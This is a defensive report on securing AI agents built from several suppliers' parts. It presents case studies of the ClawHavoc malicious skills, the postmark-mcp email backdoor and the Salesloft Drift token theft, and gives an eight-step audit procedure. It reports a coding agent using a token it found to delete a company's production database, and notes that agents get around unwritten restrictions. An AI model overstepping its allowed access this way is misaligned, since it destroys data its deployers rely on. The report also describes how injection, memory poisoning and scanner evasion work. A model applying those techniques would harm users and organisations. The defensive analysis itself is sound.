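# Securing AI Agent Systems Built from Several Providers: Supplier Audits, Trust Boundaries, Monitoring and Incident Response

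## Multi-provider agent systems and their trust boundaries

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and continue. Organisations use agents to read documents, answer customers and write code, and to act in other systems by sending messages, changing records or moving money. They often assemble an agent from other companies' parts, with the model from one firm and the tools from several others. Each firm can change its part after the organisation has connected it. Securing such a system means deciding how far to trust each part, checking what passes between the parts, and preparing for one of them to fail.

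A *capability* is one thing an agent can do through a part outside the model, such as reading a mailbox or issuing a payment. The *capability provider* is the company or person who supplies, hosts or updates that part. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or commands pass between parts that the deployer trusts to different degrees, so they must be checked there.

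### The agent loop and its layers

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates this loop with an expense claim. A user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. One hotel charge is rejected because it exceeds the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks permission to fetch the expenses policy from a shared drive, then tries again. Agents are useful because they can take steps like these that nobody scripted, but this also means no one can list in advance everything an agent will do.

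The model contributes only the text of each plan. The rest happens in the layers around it, and different parties control them. The company that trains the model controls the model. The *harness* is the software that assembles each prompt, turns the model's output into an actual tool call and feeds the result back; a deployer may write its own or buy one. *Guardrails* are the rules and filters that limit what goes in and what comes out, and both the model's developer and the deployer may run some. Tools belong to whoever supplies them. Memory, the record that an agent carries from one session to the next, is an odder case: the deployer may well store it, but its contents come from whatever the agent has read. (Usage varies. Anthropic counts guardrails as part of the harness, and Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" for the software that adds tools and memory.)

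### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides the work of securing agents among several parties. Model developers anticipate how others will deploy their models and keep working on defences against attack. Deployers isolate the environment the agent runs in, restrict its access, check inputs and outputs, watch for abnormal behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs that an investigator could use. Users decide what to delegate to an agent, and the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. Third parties, such as merchants and website hosts, may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has.

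The fifth party is the firms that supply tools and harnesses. The brief's list defines them but assigns them no duties. That gap is a large part of the problem for an organisation that buys most of its agent from such firms, because it must use contracts and inspections to secure what no one has otherwise promised. The Forum offers a sensible principle for filling the gap: guidance should follow control, so each party should answer for the layers it can change. An organisation needs an inventory to apply this principle.

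### An example: the insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer runs a claims agent. A customer uploads a repair estimate. The agent reads it, looks up the policy, agrees a price with a repair firm, writes to the customer and pays. The insurer wrote the harness and stores the agent's memory on its own servers. Six other parts each come from a different provider.

| Part | Provider | What it can reach | Who can change it |
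|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway: software that sends the insurer's requests to two model providers | An open-source project | Every prompt and reply, and the keys to both model accounts | The project's maintainers, through new releases; behind it, each model provider can change its model |
| Skill for reading PDFs: an installable package of instructions and scripts | A publisher on a public marketplace | Every document a customer uploads, and any file its scripts can open | The publisher, through updates |
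| Customer-database connector: a hosted service that links the agent to the database | A software company | Customer records, through an access token it holds | The software company, at any time |
| Tool server for email: a program that offers the agent a "send" tool | An independent developer | The text, recipients and attachments of every outgoing message | The developer, through new versions of the package |
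| Payment tool | A payment company | The claims account, up to the limit the insurer sets | The payment company; the insurer sets the limit |
| Repair firm's agent | The repair firm | The claim details it receives, and the insurer's agent, through its replies | The repair firm and its own suppliers |

An *access token* is a digital key that lets its holder act on an account without the password. Tool servers usually connect to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections.

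Every row marks a trust boundary, but the insurer has very different powers at each. It can inspect the skill and the email server, install a particular version and refuse the next one. It can do none of this with the connector. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a hosted tool can change its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it. The insurer has even less control over the repair firm's agent. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents deal with another organisation's. It must then depend on shared rules or, on the open internet, verify everything itself.

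The insurer's use of agents is also bold. Reid and colleagues consulted firms, including insurers, in mid-2026 and found outward-facing agents mostly in narrow roles, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering queries from a handbook. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Reading customer records and paying claims are both outside that advice, so an insurer that uses agents for them needs to know exactly which systems and checks lie between a PDF sent by a stranger and a payment from its bank account.

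### Why the model cannot be the boundary

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody should count on the model to read everything, obey the insurer and ignore any instruction in a customer's document. The article starts with an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers found a proper fix, the parameterised query, which marks the user's text as data so that the database engine can never execute it.

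A language model has no equivalent, because instructions and documents reach it as one stream of text, and it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all of it. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a screening system to approve the application, the model receives that line in the same stream as the recruiter's instruction to score the CV. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that a less privileged party can induce to misuse its privileges.

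Developers label the text a model reads to mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels good engineering practice but concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical web text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability when the labels were right, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every passage was labelled as user text, so the labels had almost no effect on the result. Across 1,000 attempts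 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models are getting better at resisting injection attacks. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, about 0.1% of single injection attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model, and the figure was 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates are good for a filter but poor for a trust boundary, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

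Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, proposed a blunter rule: trust a model exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. As a description of how models behave this is too harsh. As a rule for design it is about right, because the attacker chooses the input. AWS's *Design principles* for agent security put the same conclusion in one line: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." Brauchler also suggested an exercise that any deployer can do on paper, which is to replace each model in the design with an attacker and see what that attacker could reach. Put a dishonest claimant in the place of the insurer's agent, and the claimant holds the customer database, the email account and the payment tool. (How far one agent should combine such capabilities is a question for the section on the GitHub tool-server leak.)

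### Three routes of attack

The Frontier Model Forum lists three main ways to attack an agent system. One is *prompt injection*, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. A user may type it directly, or an attacker may plant it in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions for an email agent to gather and forward sensitive messages.

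*Memory poisoning* works over a longer period. The attacker gets false or malicious material into the agent's stored record, and the harness loads it again in later sessions, long after the original document has gone. At the insurer, a planted note saying that a certain garage needs no second quote could affect payments for months. An investigator who checked only the documents from the day of a suspicious payment would find nothing odd.

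The third route is through the *tools* themselves. An attacker who compromises a tool can run malicious code and can also feed text straight into the model's input. The usual software checks, such as fixing the version, verifying the signature and reviewing the source, cover the code but not this text. They also don't cover the data a tool retrieves. Anthropic notes that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data," since an uncompromised tool can still fetch a deceptive document.

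How much an attacker gains by any of these routes depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in its workflow inherits all of the agent's rights and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving each part only the access its task needs. The insurer's PDF skill needs to read the uploaded file but doesn't need access to the customer database, the internet or the keys in the gateway.

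### Harm without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, lost its production database and backups. No intruder was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page attributes the deletion to a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the agent used a long-lived, account-wide token that it had found on a developer's machine.

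Railway already delayed deletion by 48 hours when a person deleted a storage volume through the dashboard, so that they could change their mind. But when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the data immediately. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that most of the company's protections covered the interfaces people click through, whereas agents tend to use the API and MCP. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

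Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the Cursor agent and Railway's infrastructure. All four companies in the chain share some blame. The model could have paused for approval, the harness could have required confirmation, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept such a powerful token where the agent couldn't access it. Each company could have assumed that another was providing the necessary safeguards.

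Better models will not eliminate this kind of failure. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

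### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

Railway's 48-hour delay applies whether the command comes from an attacker, a mistaken agent or a tired engineer. It is a *deterministic* control because code or infrastructure enforces it, and nothing in the model's input can override it. Other deterministic controls include isolated execution environments, narrow tokens, spending caps and *outbound controls*, which limit where an agent can send data. A *probabilistic* control only makes a bad outcome less likely. Examples include classifiers that flag suspicious text and training that teaches a model to resist injection.

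Anthropic has published figures for one such control, a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent. It stops about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task, and also blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. Human approval is also a probabilistic control, though people often treat it as the firmest check. Users of the coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so this is not an error rate, but Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

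David C advises putting the main effort into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do. That seems right, with two reservations. First, a deterministic control enforces only what somebody wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of outdated allow lists and of systems that check a permission only at start-up. Anthropic adds that permission to contact an approved service amounts to permission to use every function the service offers. Second, such rules cannot judge meaning. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that deterministic controls alone can strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and recommends adding classifiers.

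This is the reason for *defence in depth*, the use of several independent controls against the same harm, so that if one fails, another can still prevent it. Independence is hard to achieve, as the arithmetic in the section on LiteLLM will show. A second model that reads the same PDF to guard the first is open to the same injected text, a weakness Brauchler pointed out in "watchdog" designs. For the payment tool, the insurer might have the payment company refuse any transfer above £2,000 or to an account that is not on a list of registered repairers, and the agent could not change either rule. A false claim for £1,900 from a registered garage would still go through. To catch it, the insurer needs a fraud model or a claims handler, either of which will sometimes be wrong.

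## Auditing installable skills and tools: ClawHub and postmark-mcp

The insurer can inspect its PDF skill and its email server before installing them, but an inspection can only find malicious code that is already there. In early 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to a public marketplace, and a quick inspection would have caught most of them. A thorough code review of the email server postmark-mcp would have found nothing malicious on the day it appeared in September 2025, because its developer added the malicious line two days later.

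### How malicious skills filled ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Users often give it access to their files, command line and account keys, and they extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Each skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. When a skill's description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them using whatever access it already has.

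According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. The first malicious skill, supposedly a trading bot, appeared on 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven publishers uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

The security firm Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace, and had checked each finding. Of the 341 malicious skills, 335 used nearly the same trick. Each had a plausible name, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and professional-looking documentation, which Antiy found ran to 500 to 700 lines and was probably written with AI. The attacker told readers, under "Prerequisites", to install a helper program first. Windows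 users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open, with the password printed beside it. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram for $500–1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, server login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

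Most of these packages therefore used a few lines of English to lead the reader to malware, rather than containing it themselves. Among the rest, two market-search tools worked as promised but also ran a backdoor, around line 180 of the code, whenever the user searched. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. A weather assistant read the file in which OpenClaw stored its keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

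ClawHub's first measure was to let any logged-in user report a skill and to hide skills that three different users had reported. Antiy judged this necessary but far from sufficient. When it published its analysis on 5 February, 60 packages from one malicious account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub began later that month to send every skill to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal also has a language model read the whole package and summarise what it does. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe."

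Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two of them reused the fake prerequisite from ClawHavoc, and one of these had passed the automated audit. Another publisher had put the malicious command at the top of a README file and added 22 MB of filler, which made the file too big for many scanners to process. A different security firm had exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) also described malicious skills on ClawHub that used more covert methods than the early ones.

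### Why the published counts differ

Reports of ClawHavoc give three totals that seem to conflict. They come from different dates, and one of them covers the marketplace's whole history.

| Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the researchers searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 | Koi: the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 11.9% |
| 5 February | 1,184 | Antiy: every package in the registry's history, including ones that ClawHub had removed | No matching total |
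| 16 February | 824 | Koi: a running total, as ClawHub grew to more than 10,700 skills | At most 7.7% |

The largest of the three counts is not the latest, so 341, 824 and 1,184 do not show a rise over time. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills that remained on ClawHub after the first clean-up would not give a valid percentage, since many of the 1,184 were already gone. The 7.7% is also approximate, because Koi's 824 may include skills that were no longer available by 16 February.

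A fourth figure is harder to justify. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's statement that the campaign planted over 800 skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That would mean the registry held about 4,000 skills, well under half the number Koi recorded when it counted 824 malicious ones. Someone probably divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier registry size.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

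*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an academic audit, covers 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. It used static analysis, which searches code and text for risky patterns without running anything, and then a language model to classify the results. The audit flagged at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. The most common problems were ways for data to leak out (13.3%) and ways for a skill to gain more access than it should have (11.8%). Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as those without.

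The share of skills with a malicious author is much smaller. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a critical security flaw in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, but only 76 confirmed malicious payloads, or about 1.9% if each was in a separate skill. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identifies 49 as likely malicious, which is also 1.9%. In the largest of these samples the gap is wider still. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined the 67,453 skills on ClawHub that had a verdict from the marketplace's automated review on 31 May 2026. That review rated 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. (The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners they studied.)

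A vulnerability is a weakness or capability that could lead to harm, regardless of the author's intent. Koc and colleagues describe two examples in which nobody had set out to steal anything. The first is a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the desktop app's existing login. One scanner gave it the top risk score of 100, but the marketplace still rated it clean because it works exactly as described. The second is a controller for Roku televisions by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer. It received a "suspicious" rating because it could take commands through a Telegram channel that the author had not properly disclosed.

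A high rate of flagged skills could therefore mean widespread malice or many false alarms, as *Context Matters* (2026) points out. Running the skills is one way to tell. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes a study that checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed two types of attacker, one that steals data and one that hijacks the agent. The insurer should care about careless skills as well as malicious ones, since a skill that writes customers' details to a public log would harm them just as data theft would. The insurer can often fix or restrict a vulnerable skill, but it should never install one from a dishonest publisher.

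### What scanners miss

Malware scanners detect known malicious files, and static analysers detect dangerous patterns in code. Neither is well suited to assessing a sentence such as "send a copy of each document to the archive", which could describe routine office work or theft, depending on who controls the archive and whether the user knows about it.

Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested ways to screen skills, using 35 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones. Fixed rules, which checked signatures, file hashes, version numbers and code patterns, let through 52.9% of the malicious skills. A language model that checked whether each skill's description, permissions and instructions agreed let through 42.9%. It caught deceptive wording but missed structural faults such as a missing signature. Using both methods cut the figure to 7.9% but also rejected two of the ten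 harmless skills. These numbers are rough because the sample is small and two of the three percentages do not correspond to a whole number of skills out of 35.

The ClawHub data shows the same division of labour on a far larger scale. Of the skills the marketplace judged "malicious", VirusTotal missed 27.2% and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which concentrates on instructions and declared capabilities, missed 93.2%. Among the suspicious skills, 77.2% were flagged by neither VirusTotal nor the static analyser, while SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of them. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. About a quarter of the malicious verdicts had no scanner flag and were based on other evidence, such as where the package came from.

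These are not true miss rates, because a language model gave the final verdicts and Koc and colleagues had no released human labels to compare them with. *Agent Skills in the Wild* gives more reliable error rates for detecting vulnerabilities, though not for detecting malice. On 200 hand-labelled skills, its method missed 17.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 13.3% of its alarms were false.

A deployer should run at least one scanner of each type and treat an alarm as a reason to inspect the skill more closely. It should give much less weight to a clean result, because none of the three scanners on ClawHub fully observes what a skill does when it runs.

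### postmark-mcp: a clean start and a bad update

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP tool server on GitHub so that agents could send email through it. On 15 September 2025, someone unconnected with the company copied that code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

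The copied tool worked, but in version 1.0.16 the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The agent had no way to notice. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code, which shows that after each message the tool reported success to the agent and listed the visible recipient and the subject, but not the blind copy.

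The postmark-mcp package was clean for only two days before the backdoor appeared, though Koi, which discovered the backdoor, described a tool that had worked well for 15 versions and become part of developers' daily routine. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. According to Snyk's timeline, the last release, 1.0.18, came out the same day, and the package was gone from npm by 25 September.

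The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi cited 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. These figures are consistent because the package was available for only about ten days. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected by assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation.

If the insurer had audited version 1.0.15, its reviewers would have found a copy of a real company's harmless code, and a test run would have shown emails going only to the right people. If the insurer had then let its systems install new versions automatically, the blind copies would have started without anyone at the insurer making a decision. The audit could not have found the line that sent them, because the developer had not yet written it. After the developer deleted the package from npm, existing installations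 kept running.

Anyone who asked Postmark on the first day whether the npm package was its own would have learned that it was not. The company said afterwards that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that developers who used the official version on GitHub avoided the attack. Checking the publisher's identity only catches impostors, though, and a real publisher can become dishonest or have its account stolen, as the section on LiteLLM describes. The insurer therefore has to check who made a part, what it does now and what each update changes.

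### An audit procedure

The cases and measurements above suggest eight steps. The first five lead to a decision about one version of a skill or tool server, and the last three keep that decision up to date.

1. **Identify the publisher.** Start from the supplier's own website and follow its link to the package. A search by name is risky: ClawHavoc included 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own software. A respectable profile proves little, since the publisher of postmark-mcp appeared to be an established developer in Paris with real projects. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* listing does record some warning signs for version 1.0.18. The package had one contributor and no declared source repository, and no other package depended on it. Plenty of honest new packages look like this, so these signs call for more questions rather than automatic refusal.

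2. **Review the source.** Inspect the package that will actually run, because the code in a public repository may differ from it. Open every file, including any that a scanner skipped because of its size. Read the main code as well as the installation scripts. If the publisher has encrypted or disguised part of the package, treat that part as unreviewed and do not install it.

3. **Read the instructions.** A person should read SKILL.md, or the descriptions that a tool server gives the agent, from beginning to end. The reader should look for any request to install another program, fetch further instructions from the internet, send data somewhere or hide an action from the user. An AI reviewer can help but, like the agent, is open to injected text.

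4. **Compare declared access with observed access.** Before testing, write down which files, accounts and internet addresses the task requires. Check this list against the permissions that the publisher requests, then against what the part really uses in the next step. Unit 42 recommends comparing every outside connection with the documentation and investigating any that the publisher did not mention.

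5. **Run it in a sandbox with decoy data.** A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the part can do no real damage. Fill it with invented customers and fake access tokens, then try every feature, because some backdoors run only during normal use. Record which files the part opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to reach. With an email server, check the full recipient list in the email provider's logs as well as the tool's own report. Koc and colleagues consider this kind of test the most accurate signal, though an expensive one for a whole marketplace. A deployer with a dozen skills can more easily afford it.

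6. **Pin the approved version.** Record a cryptographic hash of the package and set the installer to reject anything that does not match.

7. **Compare each update with the approved version.** Read the changed lines, and repeat the sandbox run if they affect what the part can reach or where it sends data.

8. **Decide in advance what will trigger a new audit.** Suitable triggers include a change of publisher, a new outside connection, a public malware report or a worse scanner verdict. The deployer's own changes count too. A skill that was safe with access to one folder needs another look before it gets access to a mailbox.

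### Pinning, signing and update review

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to create a different file with the same fingerprint. A version number doesn't offer this assurance because it is only a label the publisher chooses. The insurer should also pin any other packages the skill installs, because an attacker could change one of those instead.

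A digital signature shows that whoever holds a certain private key approved the file. This helps to expose an impostor, but a dishonest publisher can also sign a malicious update. Signing was still only a proposal on ClawHub when Koc and colleagues published their study.

Neither measure covers material that a skill downloads while it runs. Money-radar, one of the skills that Unit 42 found, posed as an adviser on foreign bank accounts and brokers. Each time someone used it, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time by editing that list, without changing the skill or its hash. The insurer should reject a skill that takes its instructions from a live web page, or block the connection and see whether the skill still works.

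Automated tools can help compare updates. Badhe and colleagues tested one on 100 harmless and 100 malicious updates to real skills. It first checked for a different publisher, unapproved dependencies, new permissions and new tools. Then it converted the old and new instructions into lists of numbers and scored how closely the two lists matched in direction, with 1 meaning identical. When it flagged scores below 0.80, it caught all the malicious updates but also flagged 37 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.70, it still caught all the malicious updates and flagged only five harmless ones.

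This is encouraging, but the test updates were easier to detect than the postmark-mcp update would have been. Simple checks caught 80 of the malicious updates. The other 20 contained rewritten instructions and scored no higher than 0.46 for similarity, so they were easy to separate from harmless edits. The postmark-mcp developer changed one line in a long file and needed no new permission, tool or dependency, so an update like that would probably score close to 1 and pass. A person comparing the two versions line by line would see an unfamiliar email address almost at once. For any part that can send messages, move money or read customer records, someone should read every changed line, even when the similarity score is high.

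### The cost of delay

Pinning delays good updates along with bad ones. If the insurer approves a security fix two weeks after the publisher releases it, attackers have had two weeks to study the fix and exploit the old version. This delay matters especially for a PDF reader, because anyone who files a claim can send it a malicious document.

A long enough waiting period before installation would have helped in both attacks. Koi exposed the mass upload to ClawHub one day after it happened. The malicious release of postmark-mcp was publicly disclosed after eight days, so a company that waited a week would have installed the backdoor just before the news broke. Two weeks would have been enough. Waiting doesn't help if nobody discovers the problem or if the marketplace fails to act, as with the padded README file that remained available for two months after its exposure.

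A reasonable policy is to wait two weeks before installing routine updates and to review security fixes the day they appear. If the reviewer cannot finish that day, the insurer can switch off the skill and have staff read the documents. A publisher's claim that an update fixes a security flaw should not be enough to skip the two-week wait. ClawHavoc included 28 fake auto-updaters, and "urgent security fix" is an obvious label for the next attacker to use. The insurer should look for a public advisory from someone else, or confirm from the changed code that the flaw existed. It should also give each pin an expiry date, so that a forgotten approval does not keep an old, vulnerable version in service for years.

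Good isolation makes either choice less risky. A PDF skill that can read only one document and cannot reach the internet has few ways to cause harm, whether the threat is an unpatched flaw or a malicious update.

### Auditing the insurer's PDF skill

The insurer has good reason to be careful with this skill. By mid-February 2026, Koi had found malicious skills on ClawHub disguised as PDF tools, among other things, and Unit 42's list of harmful skills includes one called "pdfcheck". The insurer's skill only needs to open a repair estimate, extract the text and return it to the agent, so excessive access is easy to spot.

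| Check | What the insurer does | Evidence that leads to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Follows a link from the publisher's own website to the package | No such link exists, or the name imitates a better-known tool |
| Source | Opens every file and runs two types of scanner | Confirmed malware, or a file that nobody can inspect |
| Instructions | Has a person read SKILL.md in full | A demand to install a separate program, paste in a command or load instructions from the internet |
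| Access | Allows the skill to read one uploaded file and write one text file | The skill will not work without customer records, gateway keys or an internet connection |
| Sandbox run | Processes 50 invented estimates, with a fake access token stored in a nearby folder | The skill opens the token file or tries to contact any outside address |
| Updates | Compares each new version with the pinned one | A new outside address, an unexplained dependency or a change of owner that the publisher will not explain |

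Any one item in the last column should be enough. SkillSpector raised a general risk warning on 32.7% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean, so such a warning should not be enough on its own, and the insurer should find out what caused it. If the skill asks for access to a whole folder when it needs one file, the insurer can limit it to that file and repeat the test.

If the publisher passes every check except the first, the insurer should still refuse the skill. Otherwise, it would have to check every future update for a malicious line that an unknown person might have added. A PDF skill also takes little work to write. The insurer could write its own instructions for using an established PDF library and audit only the library, so it wouldn't have to trust an unknown publisher as well.

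## Auditing hosted suppliers that hold access tokens: Salesloft Drift

The insurer can inspect the PDF skill but not its customer-database connector, so it has to audit the connector's supplier. The audit has to cover where the supplier keeps the insurer's access token, who can reach that token, and how soon the insurer would hear of a theft. In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat agent, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers.

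### From Drift's servers to its customers' data

Companies put Drift, a tool owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, on their websites to answer visitors and identify likely buyers. Many connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer lists, sales records and support requests, and Drift stored an access token for each connection.

The attacker had been inside Salesloft for months by then. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated, and its summary in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June the attacker downloaded code from Salesloft's GitHub account, added a guest user and set up workflows there. The attacker then got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, the Google threat analyst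 Tyler McLellan said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how anyone got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's later summary mentions personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular developer, but not how the attacker got them.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of records, then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to Amazon and to Snowflake, a data storage service. The attacker seems to have valued the credentials people had typed into the records more than the records themselves.

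Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published an hour-by-hour account of its own case. The attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August using Drift's stolen credential. Over the next two days, the attacker listed the account's record types, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the attacker counted the support cases on 16 August. The next morning, the attacker returned from a different IP address, copied the text of the cases in a little over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, which customers had probably pasted in while asking for help, and replaced them all.

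Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but nobody told Cloudflare that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the export. Salesloft's first notice also understated the problem by telling customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as compromised, but anyone who had relied on the first notice had already lost more than a week to respond.

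The often-cited figure of more than 700 victims comes from Austin Larsen, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes the same number of organisations as compromised, while Salesforce referred to a small number of customers. Larsen's wording is the safest because at least one target, Okta, lost nothing.

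### Why the thief did not need a password

Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard for giving one service access to an account in another. An administrator at the customer company started the connection in Drift and logged in to Salesforce, using a second factor such as a code on a phone if the company required one. The administrator then approved a list of permissions, or *scopes*. Salesforce issued Drift a short-lived access token, which gave access to the data, and a *refresh token*, which Drift could exchange for a new access token when the old one expired. These tokens were delegated, meaning that Drift could use the permissions the administrator had approved without the administrator being present.

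Multi-factor login protects the step where an administrator approves a connection, but the attacker did not use the login page. An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever presents it, because Salesforce checks the administrator's identity before issuing the token and does not check it again. The refresh token also outlasts the session in which the administrator created it. An older version of Salesforce's documentation gives the default setting as "valid until revoked", so a connection approved in 2022 could still have worked in 2025.

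For the same reason, the theft was hard to notice. The requests carried Drift's usual identity, and only their origin and behaviour were odd. Many came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts, and some listed their program name as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher".

### Scope, lifetime and sender

Customers can limit the damage from a supplier breach by giving the supplier less access. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had not connected it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Where a connection is necessary, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends restricting each token to the minimum privileges, and to particular servers, records and actions. Cloudflare used Drift so that website visitors could contact it, which does not seem to require access to the text of every support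 case. The insurer's connector should be able to look up one policyholder at a time, but not run a bulk export.

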